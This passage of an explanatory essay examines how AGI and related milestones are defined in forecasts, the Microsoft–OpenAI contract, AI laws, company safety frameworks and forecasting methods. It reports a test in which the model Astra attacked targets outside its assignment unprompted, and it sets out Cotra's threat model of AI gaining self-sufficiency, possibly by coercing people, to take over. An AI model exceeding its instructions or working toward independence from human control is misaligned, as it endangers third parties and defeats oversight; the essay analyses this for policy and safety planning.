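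Ngo expected unified agents to overtake services eventually and to be much more dangerous. He therefore thought services were not the best subject for safety research, even if agents took a long time to overtake them. He pointed out that cutting a 50 percent risk by a tenth does more good than cutting a 5 percent risk by nine-tenths (5 percentage points versus 4.5). These numbers are only illustrative, and the conclusion would change if services made agents much easier to control.

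Robin Hanson's February 2019 post *How lumpy AI services?* raised a separate issue, which is whether progress is "lumpy", meaning that it comes in a few big pieces instead of many small ones. Progress could be lumpy even in a world of many AI services. If a thousand services all run on one company's model, a single release could give that company an advantage in all of them, and a single flaw could make them all fail. The number of services is therefore a poor measure of how widely power is spread.

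### When the group is general and its members are not

In December 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind returned to the idea that general ability might not arrive in a single system. *Distributional AGI Safety* considers what they call "patchwork AGI", in which a group of agents with complementary skills reaches general ability before any single agent does. They argue that developers who test only individual agents could miss this, and suggest having agents trade inside controlled markets with audits and reputation records.

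This differs from Drexler's picture because the members are already agents, but it keeps his central point that the whole arrangement can be general even if no member is. For example, if ten agents could each do a different tenth of all office tasks, none would be close to AGI under any of the usual definitions. But if they could reliably pass work to one another, the group might do almost everything an office does.

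Forecasts often don't specify whether such a group counts. It would meet a definition based on the share of work AI can do, but it might never resolve Metaculus' question about weakly general AI, which requires a single unified system. General-purpose models have made this extreme case less likely. In a milder version that is already common, several copies of a model divide up a job that one copy would do worse or more slowly.

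Evaluators can test group ability directly by giving the same set of jobs to each agent alone and then to the group, with the same total budget, and comparing how many jobs get done. If the group finishes 60 percent and the best single agent finishes 55 percent, coordination adds little. If the best single agent finishes only 10 percent, tests of individual agents would badly underestimate what the group can do.

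"Service" itself needs the same treatment. Ngo worried that Drexler had replaced the fuzzy idea of AGI with an equally fuzzy idea of a service, which makes sense for a translation program but less so for a system that plans a company's future. Drexler agreed that no bright line separates safe services from unsafe agents. An observer can still ask several narrower questions about any deployed system:

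- Who chose its goal, and does the goal have an end?
- How much time, money and computing power can it use before it has to ask for more?
- Does it keep memories from one job to the next?
- Can it start new tasks or launch other agents without approval?
- Which of its decisions does a person check before they take effect?

A tax service might remember its clients for years but be unable to spend money or start agents. Two people could agree on all of that and still disagree about whether to call the service an agent.

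## What happens when a contract, a law or a safety policy needs a definition?

Two people can use the same tax service while disagreeing about whether it is an agent. But if one of them will owe the other money once it becomes an agent, they have to settle the question. With contracts, laws and safety policies, someone eventually has to rule on whether a system meets the condition.

### The AGI clause

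In 2019, Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI and got access to its technology. According to The Daily Star's *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*, OpenAI insisted that Microsoft's rights be limited once OpenAI achieved AGI. The contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Elon Musk's court case against Sam Altman. *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* reports that it defined AGI almost exactly as OpenAI's charter does. Microsoft's rights therefore depended on the phrase "most economically valuable work", which doesn't specify whether to count hours or wages.

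In 2023, OpenAI stated that its six-member nonprofit board would decide when the company had reached AGI. Such a system would be "excluded from IP [intellectual property] licenses and other commercial terms with Microsoft", as quoted by VentureBeat. OpenAI therefore stood to gain if its own board decided that it had reached AGI.

The two companies reportedly added a profit threshold that year. According to documents that The Information described in December 2024, AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The Decoder describes this as an addition to the charter's definition, so a system would have had to meet both conditions. OpenAI was losing money at the time and didn't expect an annual profit until 2029.

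The profit threshold is a poor definition of intelligence, but it makes sense as a contract term. It would have kept OpenAI from ending Microsoft's rights before OpenAI's technology could pay investors their full return. The threshold was also less exact than it looks. The condition was the *ability* to generate $100 billion, so somebody would have had to forecast what a new system could earn instead of adding up past profits.

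### An expert panel, and then a calendar

Microsoft and OpenAI changed their arrangement in October 2025. Microsoft (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI, and that several rights would no longer depend on whether AGI had been declared. The companies changed the arrangement again in April 2026, and Microsoft (2026) gives the new terms.

| Microsoft's rights | October 2025 | April 2026 |
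|---|---|---|
| Use of OpenAI's models and products | Through 2032, including models built after AGI | Through 2032 |
| Exclusive rights | Until AGI | None; the license is non-exclusive |
| Use of OpenAI's confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | The announcement doesn't mention them |
| A share of OpenAI's revenue | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |

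The panel could confirm or reject a declaration, but under the published terms only OpenAI could make one. That order was reasonable, since OpenAI had more to gain from a confirmed declaration and the panel protected Microsoft from a premature one. But according to The Decoder, the companies didn't disclose the panel's members or its criteria.

The sums at stake were still large. *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* puts Microsoft's share at 20 percent of OpenAI's revenue. If OpenAI took in $30 billion a year, it would have saved about $6 billion for each year earlier that the panel reached its verdict. *OpenAI has an AGI problem* discusses how this gave OpenAI a reason to want an early verdict and Microsoft a reason to want a late one. Microsoft also held a stake of roughly 27 percent in OpenAI, which Fortune (2025) values at about $135 billion. The stake reduced the conflict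 but did not remove it, because Microsoft would have recovered only part of each lost dollar as a shareholder.

In a joint statement on February 27, 2026, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for judging it were unchanged. Two months later, they agreed that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, takes that phrase to mean that the clause no longer applies, and The Decoder reports the same. Microsoft's announcement of the agreement doesn't mention AGI. So when Greg Brockman said in September that he believed OpenAI had reached AGI, his opinion apparently made no difference to what OpenAI owed Microsoft.

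OpenAI and Microsoft never resolved what AGI meant. They replaced the term with the years 2030 and 2032, which nobody can dispute. If OpenAI builds a system in 2028 that can do nearly all human work, Microsoft will now keep its license to that system until 2032, whereas the 2019 clause would have denied Microsoft a license to it.

Another AGI clause may have appeared as this one was ending. In February 2026, Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (2026) relayed a report that Amazon would invest $15 billion in OpenAI at once and $35 billion more if OpenAI reached an AGI milestone or went public. Amazon confirmed the amounts but said only that the second payment would follow "when certain conditions are met". Its filings list two events that can force the second payment, a stock market listing and a "Mandatory Funding Event". GeekWire reports that Amazon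 redacted the definition of the latter. According to Mentat's *The $35 billion on five days' notice*, Altman denied that the trigger was the one reported. The redacted definition may be precise enough for the two companies, but outsiders couldn't tell what a payment under it showed about AI.

### Banning something nobody has built

In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there is strong public support for it and broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely. A draft treaty from the same period, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), describes artificial superintelligence as AI "smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks".

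A law that simply banned such AI would be hard to apply, because a developer can't be sure before training a model what it will be able to do, and testing it afterwards would detect a violation only once the banned system existed. The word "all" would also create a loophole, because AI's abilities are uneven. A system could surpass people at hacking, persuasion and weapons design and still be legal because it failed at one odd visual puzzle.

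Regulators could instead ask for a forecast before each training run, but even a good forecast would stop many harmless projects. Suppose 2 of 100 planned runs would produce a banned system, and the forecast flags 90 percent of the dangerous runs and 10 percent of the others. It would flag about 12 runs, ten of them harmless, and there would still be a 19 percent chance that it missed at least one dangerous run. If superintelligence might kill everyone, as supporters of a ban fear, refusing ten harmless runs could be justified, but a 19 percent chance of missing a dangerous one would be far too high.

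The draft treaty deals with this by restricting something measurable. Its stated target is superintelligence, but it would limit the computing power used in training, and inspectors could verify compliance by tracking chips. It would also restrict dangerous research, where the limits are harder to draw.

A judge might also interpret "transformative AI" or "frontier AI" differently from specialists. The Institute for Law & AI points out that courts in many jurisdictions give legal terms their ordinary meaning. A statute can prevent this by including its own definition, but legislators then have to choose one while the technology is new and poorly understood.

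### Counting computations

The European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties, such as testing for dangerous abilities and reporting serious incidents, on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". As a first test, it presumes that a model has such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

A developer can check this in advance with a common approximation:

training calculations ≈ 6 × (number of parameters) × (number of tokens)

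Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the word fragments it trains on. Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 8 trillion tokens takes about 9.6 × 10²⁴ calculations, just under the threshold. Training it on 9 trillion tokens takes about 1.08 × 10²⁵, which is over the threshold. The model trained on 9 trillion tokens would probably be only slightly better.

The number also becomes a worse guide to ability as software improves. If software efficiency triples every year, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate, then about two years after a model is trained with 10²⁵ calculations, developers could build an equally capable one with only a tenth as many, far below the threshold. The count doesn't include what happens after training, either. Astra's two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3, for example, came from the same trained model with different harnesses.

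According to the Institute for Law & AI, American export controls in the 1990s initially defined a "high-performance computer" as one capable of 195 million theoretical operations per second. Ordinary computers improved so quickly that officials had to update the threshold six times within a decade, and the controls still became less and less effective at denying computing power to adversaries. The institute calls this "governance misspecification", meaning that a legal term stops serving the goal lawmakers had in mind.

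The AI Act makes allowance for some of this. The European Commission can change the threshold, and it can designate a model below it based on other evidence, such as the model's capabilities and number of users. A developer above the threshold can argue that its model is an exception. The threshold therefore determines who must notify the Commission and who has the burden of proof, but officials can still correct wrong classifications. The underlying standard is whether a model's capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so it rises as they improve. That suits a law aimed at new risks, but a model could eventually stop qualifying even though it is as dangerous as before.

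### How American texts handle the words

Few American documents make anything important depend on a finding that AGI or superintelligence exists. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the safety of advanced AI, instead covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and puts most of its duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) describes a provision in the defense authorization act for 2026 for a committee of senior Pentagon officials to study the military implications of AGI. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), the committee had to exist by April 1, 2026, must meet every quarter, and must report to Congress by January 31, 2027. Because the dates are fixed, the officials can start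 work without agreeing on whether AGI exists, so a loose term does little harm here. It may even help, since a committee preparing for unfamiliar systems shouldn't ignore one because it narrowly misses a definition.

The same is true of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on September 29, 2026. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, the companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, all of which they can set up whether or not anyone has built a superintelligence. The accord is also voluntary, so a company that broke it would not need to argue about definitions in court.

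A senator and a treaty negotiator could both promise to prevent superintelligence and mean quite different systems. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a Senate bill that Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, defines "artificial superintelligence" partly as AI that matches or exceeds people across *most* domains or tasks, whereas the draft treaty's gloss requires AI to be smarter than people at *all* of them. The bill's ability condition is close to what Google DeepMind has called AGI, but the bill adds other conditions, including that the AI can operate autonomously for long periods and could potentially modify itself in ways that escape human control.

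The government is also developing its own measurements. In June 2026, Trump signed an executive order that encourages developers of advanced AI to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure access to models 30 days before release. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) notes that earlier drafts had asked for 90 days. The order also provides for classified benchmarks of AI models, according to AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026). Developers can't easily train a model to pass a secret test, so officials can trust the results more. But if officials used such a test to decide which models need extra precautions, the public couldn't check their decisions.

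### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

AI companies' safety frameworks set thresholds for particular dangerous abilities rather than for AGI. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. Each has a "High" and a "Critical" level.

In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if, with tools but without human help, it can develop working zero-day exploits of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems. (A zero-day exploit uses a flaw the software's makers don't yet know about.) A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. This definition is much narrower than "AGI", and a company can design tests for it. But a clairvoyant would still need to ask how many systems count as "many" and how well defended a "hardened"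 one must be.

OpenAI has sometimes acted without establishing that a model meets a threshold. In February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity as a precaution, according to the model's system card. On August 7, Reuters reported that OpenAI had paused any internal work on Astra, then unreleased, that did not meet stronger controls, and that the company "cannot rule out" that Astra was Critical. On September 1, *Path to Astra* classified Astra as OpenAI's first Critical model in cybersecurity, and the rollout began two days later. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers can use Astra's full abilities in this area.

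"Cannot rule out" shifts the burden of proof. The company takes precautions unless it can show that the model lacks the ability, which is sensible when a mistake could do serious harm. But the phrase doesn't specify a probability, so one safety team might use it for a 2 percent chance and another for a 40 percent chance.

How much a company can rule out also depends on how many tests it runs. Suppose a model attacks 60 hardened systems and fails every time. If the attempts are independent, this rules out a success rate above about 5 percent with 95 percent confidence. But a model that succeeds 1 percent of the time would have about a 55 percent chance of failing all 60 tests (0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 0.55), and an attacker who ran it 1,000 times could expect ten successes. Ruling out a 1 percent success rate with the same confidence takes about 300 failures in a row. Even then, a better harness might reveal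 an ability that the testers missed.

On September 28, after the verdict, the UK's AI Security Institute reported tests of a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cybersecurity filters switched off, according to TNW. In 29.2 percent of simulated runs, Astra completed an attack through the software supply chain on targets outside its assignment, without being asked to. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 percent of runs. These results are alarming, but they reflect both Astra's ability to attack and its tendency to exceed its instructions. OpenAI's threshold covers only ability, so the results don't directly confirm the verdict.

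Anthropic reached the opposite judgment about another model, Mythos 5. It wrote in its June 2026 system card that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but concluded that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Both statements could be true, since a model might greatly help experts make known weapons without helping them invent new ones. The verdict depends on how Anthropic separates these two kinds of help.

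A clear threshold also doesn't guarantee a particular response. The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework called for halting further development of a Critical model until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards. But OpenAI decides what counts as adequate, and it can rewrite the framework. Axios reported in August that it planned to do so. In February, Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. A company can change its own safety policy alone, whereas it needs the other side's agreement to change a contract and the legislature's to change a law.

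### Who decides, and who gains?

| Condition | Who decides | Evidence | Who gains from a "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI clause before October 2025 | OpenAI's board | The charter's definition and, reportedly, ability to generate about $100 billion in profit | OpenAI |
| AGI clause from October 2025 | OpenAI declares, an expert panel verifies | Unpublished criteria | OpenAI |
| Microsoft's license since April 2026 | Nobody needs to | The calendar | Nobody |
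| Systemic risk under the AI Act | The European Commission | Training calculations, then other evidence | The public, if the model is dangerous; the developer takes on extra duties |
| Outright ban on superintelligence | A court or treaty body | A forecast, or tests of a system that already exists | The public, if the ban prevents a disaster; the developer's rivals |
| OpenAI's Critical level | OpenAI | Mostly its own tests | The public, if safeguards work; OpenAI gets costs and publicity |

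The contract had an advantage over the safety policy because its parties had opposing interests. Microsoft had the money and the motive to challenge a weak claim of AGI, and it negotiated for an expert panel. People who might be harmed by a cyberattack have no comparable right to challenge OpenAI's verdict on a model.

OpenAI has reasons both to avoid a Critical verdict and to reach one. The verdict delays sales and requires expensive safeguards, but calling a model too dangerous to release in full also advertises its power. That makes the verdict on Astra somewhat hard to interpret, though a company that only wanted to sell quickly would not have paused its work in August.

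OpenAI has some internal oversight through its nonprofit foundation, whose Safety and Security Committee oversees safety across the company, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, has no vote on the for-profit company's board, which gives him some distance from its commercial decisions. Most of the foundation's other directors sit on both boards.

Outside evaluators would provide a stronger check. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to having third-party evaluators work inside the company, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would match this. The evaluators could see unpublished test results and report whether a "cannot rule out" verdict followed 60 failed attacks or 300. But each company will still decide whether its own model has crossed the threshold unless it gives the evaluators a say in that decision.

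## Which milestone should guide which decision?

Most people who consult AI forecasts are trying to decide something, such as when to guard a model against theft or whether to start a six-year degree. They need a milestone that bears on that decision and comes early enough for them to act on it. OpenAI and Microsoft could replace their AGI clause with calendar dates because they only had to settle what each owed the other.

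### Four criteria that conflict

Zach Stein-Perlman thinks a good forecasting target tracks something people care about and is easy to forecast. He is less sure whether it should also be simple or concrete, and whether it should depend only on the AI rather than on other facts about the world. The table applies these criteria to four familiar targets.

| Target | Tracks something that matters | Easy to forecast | Concrete | Depends on the AI alone |
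|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR time horizon of 167 hours | Indirectly | Fairly, from past trends | Yes | Mostly, though the test setup matters |
| HLMI | Yes, but it may come too late | No | Partly | Mostly, though wages matter |
| World output growing 32 percent a year | Yes, for prosperity | No | Yes | No |
| Point of no return | Yes, for catastrophe | No | No | No |

The criteria conflict because people mostly care about AI's effects on the world, which depend on laws, factories and rivals as well as on what the AI can do. A forecaster can avoid those other factors by asking only how a model scores on a test, but then somebody has to work out what the score means outside the test. For example, Sarma and colleagues point out that whether a new ability helps attackers more than defenders depends partly on practical barriers to using it.

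The method also affects which targets are easy to forecast. Estimates of the human brain's computing power are most useful for predicting humanlike abilities, while models of economic growth are most useful for predicting growth. A forecaster may therefore pick the target that suits her method, even if her readers need a different one.

Stein-Perlman also quotes the researcher Michael Aird, who suggests that for some decisions it may be more useful to know when AI will reach various earlier levels of ability, in what order and how far apart, than to know when transformative AI will arrive.

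Suppose transformative AI arrives in 2036. In one future, AI becomes good at finding flaws in other AI systems in 2029 and at breaking into well-defended networks in 2034, so safety researchers get five years of help before the hacking becomes a serious threat. In another future, the two dates are swapped, and those five years are the most dangerous. A forecast of 2036 is correct in both futures, but people should prepare for them very differently.

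### Ord's defense of a vague target

Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies AI risk at Oxford, defends terms like AGI with the same image Toner used against them. *Broad Timelines* (Ord, 2026) describes hikers who see a mountain rising through a cloud. They won't be able to say exactly when they enter the cloud, but the word "cloud" is still useful at the bottom, where they decide to rope themselves together for the poor visibility and bring cameras for the view from above. Ord agrees with Toner that such concepts become much less useful up close.

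His own target is transformative AI, which he defines loosely. It might be the point when AI could take over from humanity if misaligned, has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or has doubled the rate of technological progress.

A critic in the discussion of the essay objected that these milestones differ a lot, and that each adds its own vagueness to the original problem. People might argue for years about whether AI could take over, just as they have argued about AGI. It is also unclear how to distinguish "permanently unemployable" from "unemployed". The critic expected Ord's milestones to become less useful as AI approached them, which is the same complaint Ord makes about AGI.

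Ord accepted that his milestones are vague and could be reached at different times, but said he knew of no crisp definition that would serve the same purpose. He wants to know the deadline for work such as solving alignment (making AI pursue the goals people intend). If he forecast when AI could replace people in 99 percent of fully remote jobs, he would still need to forecast how that date relates to the deadline. He would also have to study the last 1 percent of jobs, some of which may stay human for reasons unrelated to how dangerous AI is, such as legal responsibility or personal relationships.

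In the podcast interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), Ord similarly argues that even if the trend in METR's time horizons continued perfectly, nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to AGI.

Simple arithmetic supports him. Suppose a forecaster's date for the remote-jobs milestone has a standard deviation of four years, and her estimate of the gap between that milestone and the deadline has a standard deviation of three years. If the errors are independent, her date for the deadline has a standard deviation of five years (√(4² + 3²)). Even if she learned the exact date of the milestone, her date for the deadline would still have a standard deviation of three years.

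A forecaster who skips the proxy still has to judge how observable progress relates to the deadline, but she doesn't write that judgment down. If she publishes one forecast of the proxy and another of how the proxy relates to the deadline, other people can check the first and argue about the second.

Ord's wording also shows why the critic's objection matters. He first joins his three milestones with "or", but his median of 2038 is for AI that could take over the world *and* is at least doubling the pace of science. If AI became able to take over in 2033 and doubled the pace of science in 2038, it would meet the "or" definition five years before the "and" definition, and alignment researchers would need to be ready by 2033.

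The vagueness does much less harm when Ord uses the target to choose projects. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so a project that takes five years to produce results keeps about 80 percent of its expected value. If a stricter reading of the deadline raised that chance to 40 percent, the project would keep 60 percent. A project that would otherwise do ten times as much good as the best short-term option is the better choice in both cases. Ord can use a vague target because he sets it and acts on it himself, but a regulator who wants to fine a company for reaching the same target would need a more precise definition.

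### AI that no longer needs people

To find a more definite milestone that still tracks the danger, Ajeya Cotra proposed a "completely self-sufficient AI population" in an early 2026 post on Planned Obsolescence. This is a set of AI systems, together with the chips, power plants, factories and robots they depend on, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

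Such a population would have to do several kinds of work:

- *Stay running.* Robots would have to maintain and eventually replace the power supply, the chips and the buildings that house them.
- *Grow.* More efficient software would allow more copies on the same chips for a while. After that, the AIs would have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers and chips, and build new data centers and power sources.
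- *Adapt.* They would have to replace materials that ran short, cope with heat and pollution from their own industry, and perhaps protect themselves against geomagnetic storms.

Cotra thinks this would eventually require science far beyond what people know today, and that current AI clearly can't do it.

She chose the milestone because she studies whether AI could take over the world. If misaligned AIs killed everyone before they were self-sufficient, they would soon stop running too. An AI trying to survive would therefore have to become self-sufficient first. Self-sufficiency matters less for other routes to extinction, since an AI that wasn't trying to survive, or a person who used AI to design a pathogen, would not need to wait for it.

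AI could also take over without killing everyone, and then keep people for the physical work it couldn't do. It might become self-sufficient by manipulating or coercing people into building what it needs. So Cotra warns against waiting until AI is self-sufficient before adding safeguards. She thinks developers could instead watch current models for attempts to become less dependent on people.

Self-sufficiency fails Stein-Perlman's last criterion because it depends on deployment as well as ability. Suppose AI could run every power plant, but people still did the work by hand. If everyone died, the AIs might not be able to build enough robots in time to keep the power on. Cotra considers this dependence an advantage. She expects AI companies and chipmakers to race to automate their own work, and to do so within a couple of years of AI becoming capable of it. Anyone who expects it to take much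 longer has a real disagreement with her about the future.

Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years of her post, and more likely than not will within ten. She suspects that many people who say AGI is already here would find this forecast crazy. She welcomes that reaction because it reveals a disagreement that the word "AGI" hides.

She also expects an ambiguous period in which AI does most of the research and many robots are at work, but people still do scattered tasks throughout the supply chain, and nobody is sure whether the AIs could manage without them. The clairvoyant might not know either, because all the newspapers she could read would describe a world that still had people in it. Observers could instead measure something narrower, such as the longest time a data center and its power supply have run without human help.

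The last few tasks matter much more here than they do for remote jobs. If AIs could do everything except repair the machines that print circuits onto chips, they would survive only if they learned to make the repairs before their existing chips wore out.

Toner lists self-sufficient AI as one of four replacements for "AGI". She asks anyone who predicts that AGI will change everything to name the milestone that would cause the change and explain why.

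| Milestone | What it could lead to |
|---|---|
| Fully automated AI research | An intelligence explosion |
| AI as adaptable as people | Massive, permanent job loss |
| Self-sufficient AI | AI that can dispense with people |
| AI that is conscious or otherwise has moral status | A duty to treat AI very differently |

Separating the milestone from its effect lets people dispute either one. For example, an economist might expect fully automated AI research by 2030 but doubt that an intelligence explosion will follow, because they expect a shortage of chips. Some milestones are easier to detect than others. AI companies already publish partial measures of research automation, and ARC-AGI-3 tests one part of adaptability, but there is no agreed test for consciousness.

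For people who only want to convey how far AI might go, Toner suggests vivid events, such as civilization's energy output growing tenfold every year. Such an event would be unmistakable, but it would come far too late to guide most decisions.

### Early events that would change a forecast

A distant milestone is easier to plan around if earlier events give evidence about it. The Forecasting Research Institute developed a method called conditional trees to find such events. People make a long-range forecast, then identify which earlier events would change it most.

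Suppose a forecaster gives some catastrophe a 20 percent chance. She thinks an early indicator has a 30 percent chance of occurring by 2030, and that her forecast would rise to 40 percent if it did. If she is consistent, her two possible future forecasts must average out to her present one, which determines what she should believe if the indicator doesn't occur:

0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × x = 20%, so x = 8% / 0.7 ≈ 11%

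Finding out whether the indicator occurred would change her forecast by an average of 12 percentage points (0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 8.6). A more dramatic event would raise her forecast to 90 percent but has only a 1 percent chance of occurring. Finding out whether that event occurred would change her forecast by an average of only about 1.4 points, so the first indicator is the better one to watch.

The tree can then branch again. If the first indicator occurs, she might name a second one that has an even chance of occurring and would move her forecast from 40 percent to either 60 or 20.

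McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested the method in *Conditional Trees* on whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They counted a population below 5,000 as extinction. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, and turned the interviews into 75 questions with clear resolution criteria. Eight superforecasters then estimated how much the answer to each question would change their minds about extinction. The researchers compared 13 of these questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms.

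Nine of the 13 questions from the interviews were more informative than every one of the popular questions. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative. The best question was whether an AI disaster would kill many people and be met with an ineffective response, which scored 6.3 percent of the maximum possible. The popular question probably closest to AGI, about machines reaching parity with human intelligence, scored 0.14 percent. Learning whether AI had matched human intelligence would therefore tell these forecasters very little about whether it would cause extinction.

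Eight people is a very small sample, and these eight were relatively skeptical of the risk. The experts in the study, who were highly concerned about it, put more value on questions about advanced capabilities and alignment. The scores also don't show how people will actually react, so McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking in 2030 whether the forecasters change their minds as much as they expected to. Because the process took a lot of work, they also recommend writing only one or two questions per interview.

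Another problem is that an event can be evidence of danger and also prompt people to reduce it. One indicator was AI systems taking away people's rights on a large scale, for instance by keeping at least 5 percent of a country's voting-age citizens out of a national election. A reader noticed that the experts considered extinction more than twice as likely if this happened, and asked why it wouldn't shock governments into action. The institute replied that only four to six experts had answered each such question, and that they may have doubted it would provoke a useful response. In another of the institute's studies, a similar group thought that escalating disasters with many deaths would lower the eventual risk.

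An informative indicator can also be useless for a particular decision. In the example above, the forecast stays above 10 percent whether or not the indicator occurs, so a government that would act on any risk above 10 percent should act now. A government that would act only above 30 percent should wait and watch for the indicator.

Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) invites the public to forecast the extinction question together with four of the most informative indicators. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports an expert panel's answers about AI risks under specific scenarios for AI progress. Comparing the answers across scenarios helps show how much of the risk forecasters attribute to rapid progress.

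### RAND's triggers

In their RAND report, Sarma and colleagues recommend that officials decide in advance which observable events would make them reassess their plans. They suggest, for example, rethinking long timelines if AI can complete multiweek software projects or automate more than half of AI research.

Capability milestones should guide security policy, and transformation milestones can guide labor policy. But some think governments should support research and train talent continuously, whatever timelines they expect, because stopping and starting is expensive.

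Labor policy still needs preparation, as Sarma and colleagues stress, because governments take years to fund better unemployment insurance and build retraining programs. Suppose a program takes three years to set up, and severe job losses come 18 months after the first visible fall in employment. If the government waits for that fall before it starts, the program will be ready 18 months too late. The government therefore needs an early trigger for building the program and a later one for spending the money.

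Acting too early can also do harm, because premature rules can favor large companies that can afford to comply and can discourage research, a loss nobody will be able to measure. How early to act depends on how the harm from acting unnecessarily compares with the harm from acting too late. A $20 million safeguard that would prevent $2 billion of harm is worth having if the chance of that harm is above 1 percent. A $10 billion program that would prevent $20 billion of harm is worth having only if the chance is above 50 percent. Two officials who accept the same forecast could therefore both be right to make opposite decisions, if one is considering the safeguard and the other the program.

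Sarma and colleagues warn against treating their indicators as "trip wires" that set off automatic responses. AI has already passed professional exams and saturated benchmarks meant to last for years, and policy did not change dramatically after any one of these events. They argue that thresholds are hard to specify in advance, that people dispute their significance at the time, and that the right response depends on circumstances nobody can foresee.

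That history also supports the opposite conclusion, because officials can easily ignore a threshold that commits them to nothing. One compromise would be to require officials to review their plans and publish a decision within, say, 60 days of AI crossing a threshold, though they could still decide to change nothing.

### When people aim at the measure

A measure tends to stop working once people make it a target, an observation known as Goodhart's law. AI benchmarks already have this problem. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, and that researchers have found test questions in models' training data. People have even more reason to aim at a measure if regulation or money depends on it.

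Suppose a law required expensive security once AI did more than half of a company's AI research. A company at 55 percent could have an engineer sign off on each experiment, call the work human-led, and report 45 percent, although the AI was doing as much as before. A power company could disguise even self-sufficiency by keeping a few people in jobs that its robots could do.

Aiming at a measure is sometimes harmless or even useful. Moore's law began as an observation about progress in computer chips, which the industry then used for planning. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". The forecast remained informative because companies could meet it only by making better chips. Similarly, a trial that tests whether novices with AI can do real laboratory procedures is harder to game than a multiple-choice biology exam.

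Sarma and colleagues recommend secret test questions, tests that change every month, and evaluators outside the AI companies. They also suggest tracking several indicators at once, since a company would find it harder to manipulate all of them in the same direction.

### Matching milestones to decisions

Ord compares planning for AI to living near a volcano when experts disagree about whether it will erupt within one year or in ten or more. The town needs an evacuation plan in case the eruption comes soon, and should also start building earthworks that could divert the lava if it comes later. He thinks governments give too little attention to early dates, and that some people who already work on AI risk dismiss slower projects too quickly. No one person needs to prepare for every date, as long as somebody is working on each of them.

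The table applies this to five decisions. Sarma and colleagues meant their two triggers as reasons to revise timelines in general, but the triggers also suit some of these decisions. The concern for model security is that thieves could copy a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and run it without safeguards. The biosecurity milestone resembles companies' existing thresholds for dangerous abilities.

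| Decision | Milestone | Stage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Biosecurity safeguards:* when to restrict a model's help with pathogens | In a controlled trial, the model helps novices do dangerous laboratory work | Capability | The trial may miss an ability, or overstate the danger if novices can't get materials |
| *Job policy:* when to build support programs, and when to pay out | Build when AI completes multiweek software projects alone; pay out when jobs or wages fall in exposed occupations | Capability, then transformation | Software may be automated years before other work, and a recession can look like automation |
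| *Alignment research:* when to favor methods that could be ready within a year or two | AI substantially automates more than half of AI research | Deployment inside AI companies | Companies grade themselves and choose what to count |
| *Model security:* when to have full protection against theft in place | A model is expected to complete multiweek software projects alone | Just before capability | It relies on a forecast, and nobody can take back a stolen model if the forecast is late |
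| *Career choice:* whether to start a project that takes five or ten years | Ord's deadline, as a range of dates with probabilities | Between capability and transformation | People may never agree on when it passed |
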